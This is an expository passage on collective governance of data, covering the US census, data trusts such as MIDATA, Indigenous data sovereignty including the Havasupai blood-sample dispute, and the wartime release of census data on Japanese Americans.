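Viljoen proposes that the people affected by data should decide together what it is used for, because no individual can control what data reveals about others. A census is the closest thing to a working example on a national scale. In the United States, answering is compulsory, Congress sets the rules, and an employee who discloses someone's answers can go to prison. Officials use the results to divide seats in Congress and public money among places, so being counted brings a shared benefit. But most residents influence the census only by voting for representatives who rarely discuss it.

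A data trust is a smaller body whose trustees have a legal duty to manage data in its members' interests. Most are still plans or pilots. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, is a similar organisation that already operates. Its members store their health data, decide which studies may use it, and elect the people who run the cooperative. This gives them more bargaining power than a person clicking "accept", but a study of their data can still reveal something about people who never joined, as Adam's picture did about Ben.

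Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities. A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent may not be enough. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and their findings on its origins contradicted the tribe's own account. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the samples.

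First Nations in Canada have run their own health survey since 1997, after major national surveys left out people living on reserves. They follow the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), under which communities decide how others may use their information. Collective control may therefore reduce inequality by producing data on people whom official statistics had missed, as well as by restricting how data is used.

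A group that controls its own surveillance can still harm a minority of its members. For example, a town of 1,000 people might vote on a programme that each year would be worth £10 to every resident but cost 100 of them £150 each. The programme would do £15,000 of harm for £10,000 of benefit, but the 900 people who gained from it could outvote the 100 who lost. A rule against disparate impact could protect the 100 if they belonged to a protected group and the town had a less harmful alternative.

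Legislatures can also remove such protections. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the rest of the war. The researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that the Census Bureau gave block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans to the army, which helped soldiers round them up for internment. In 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.
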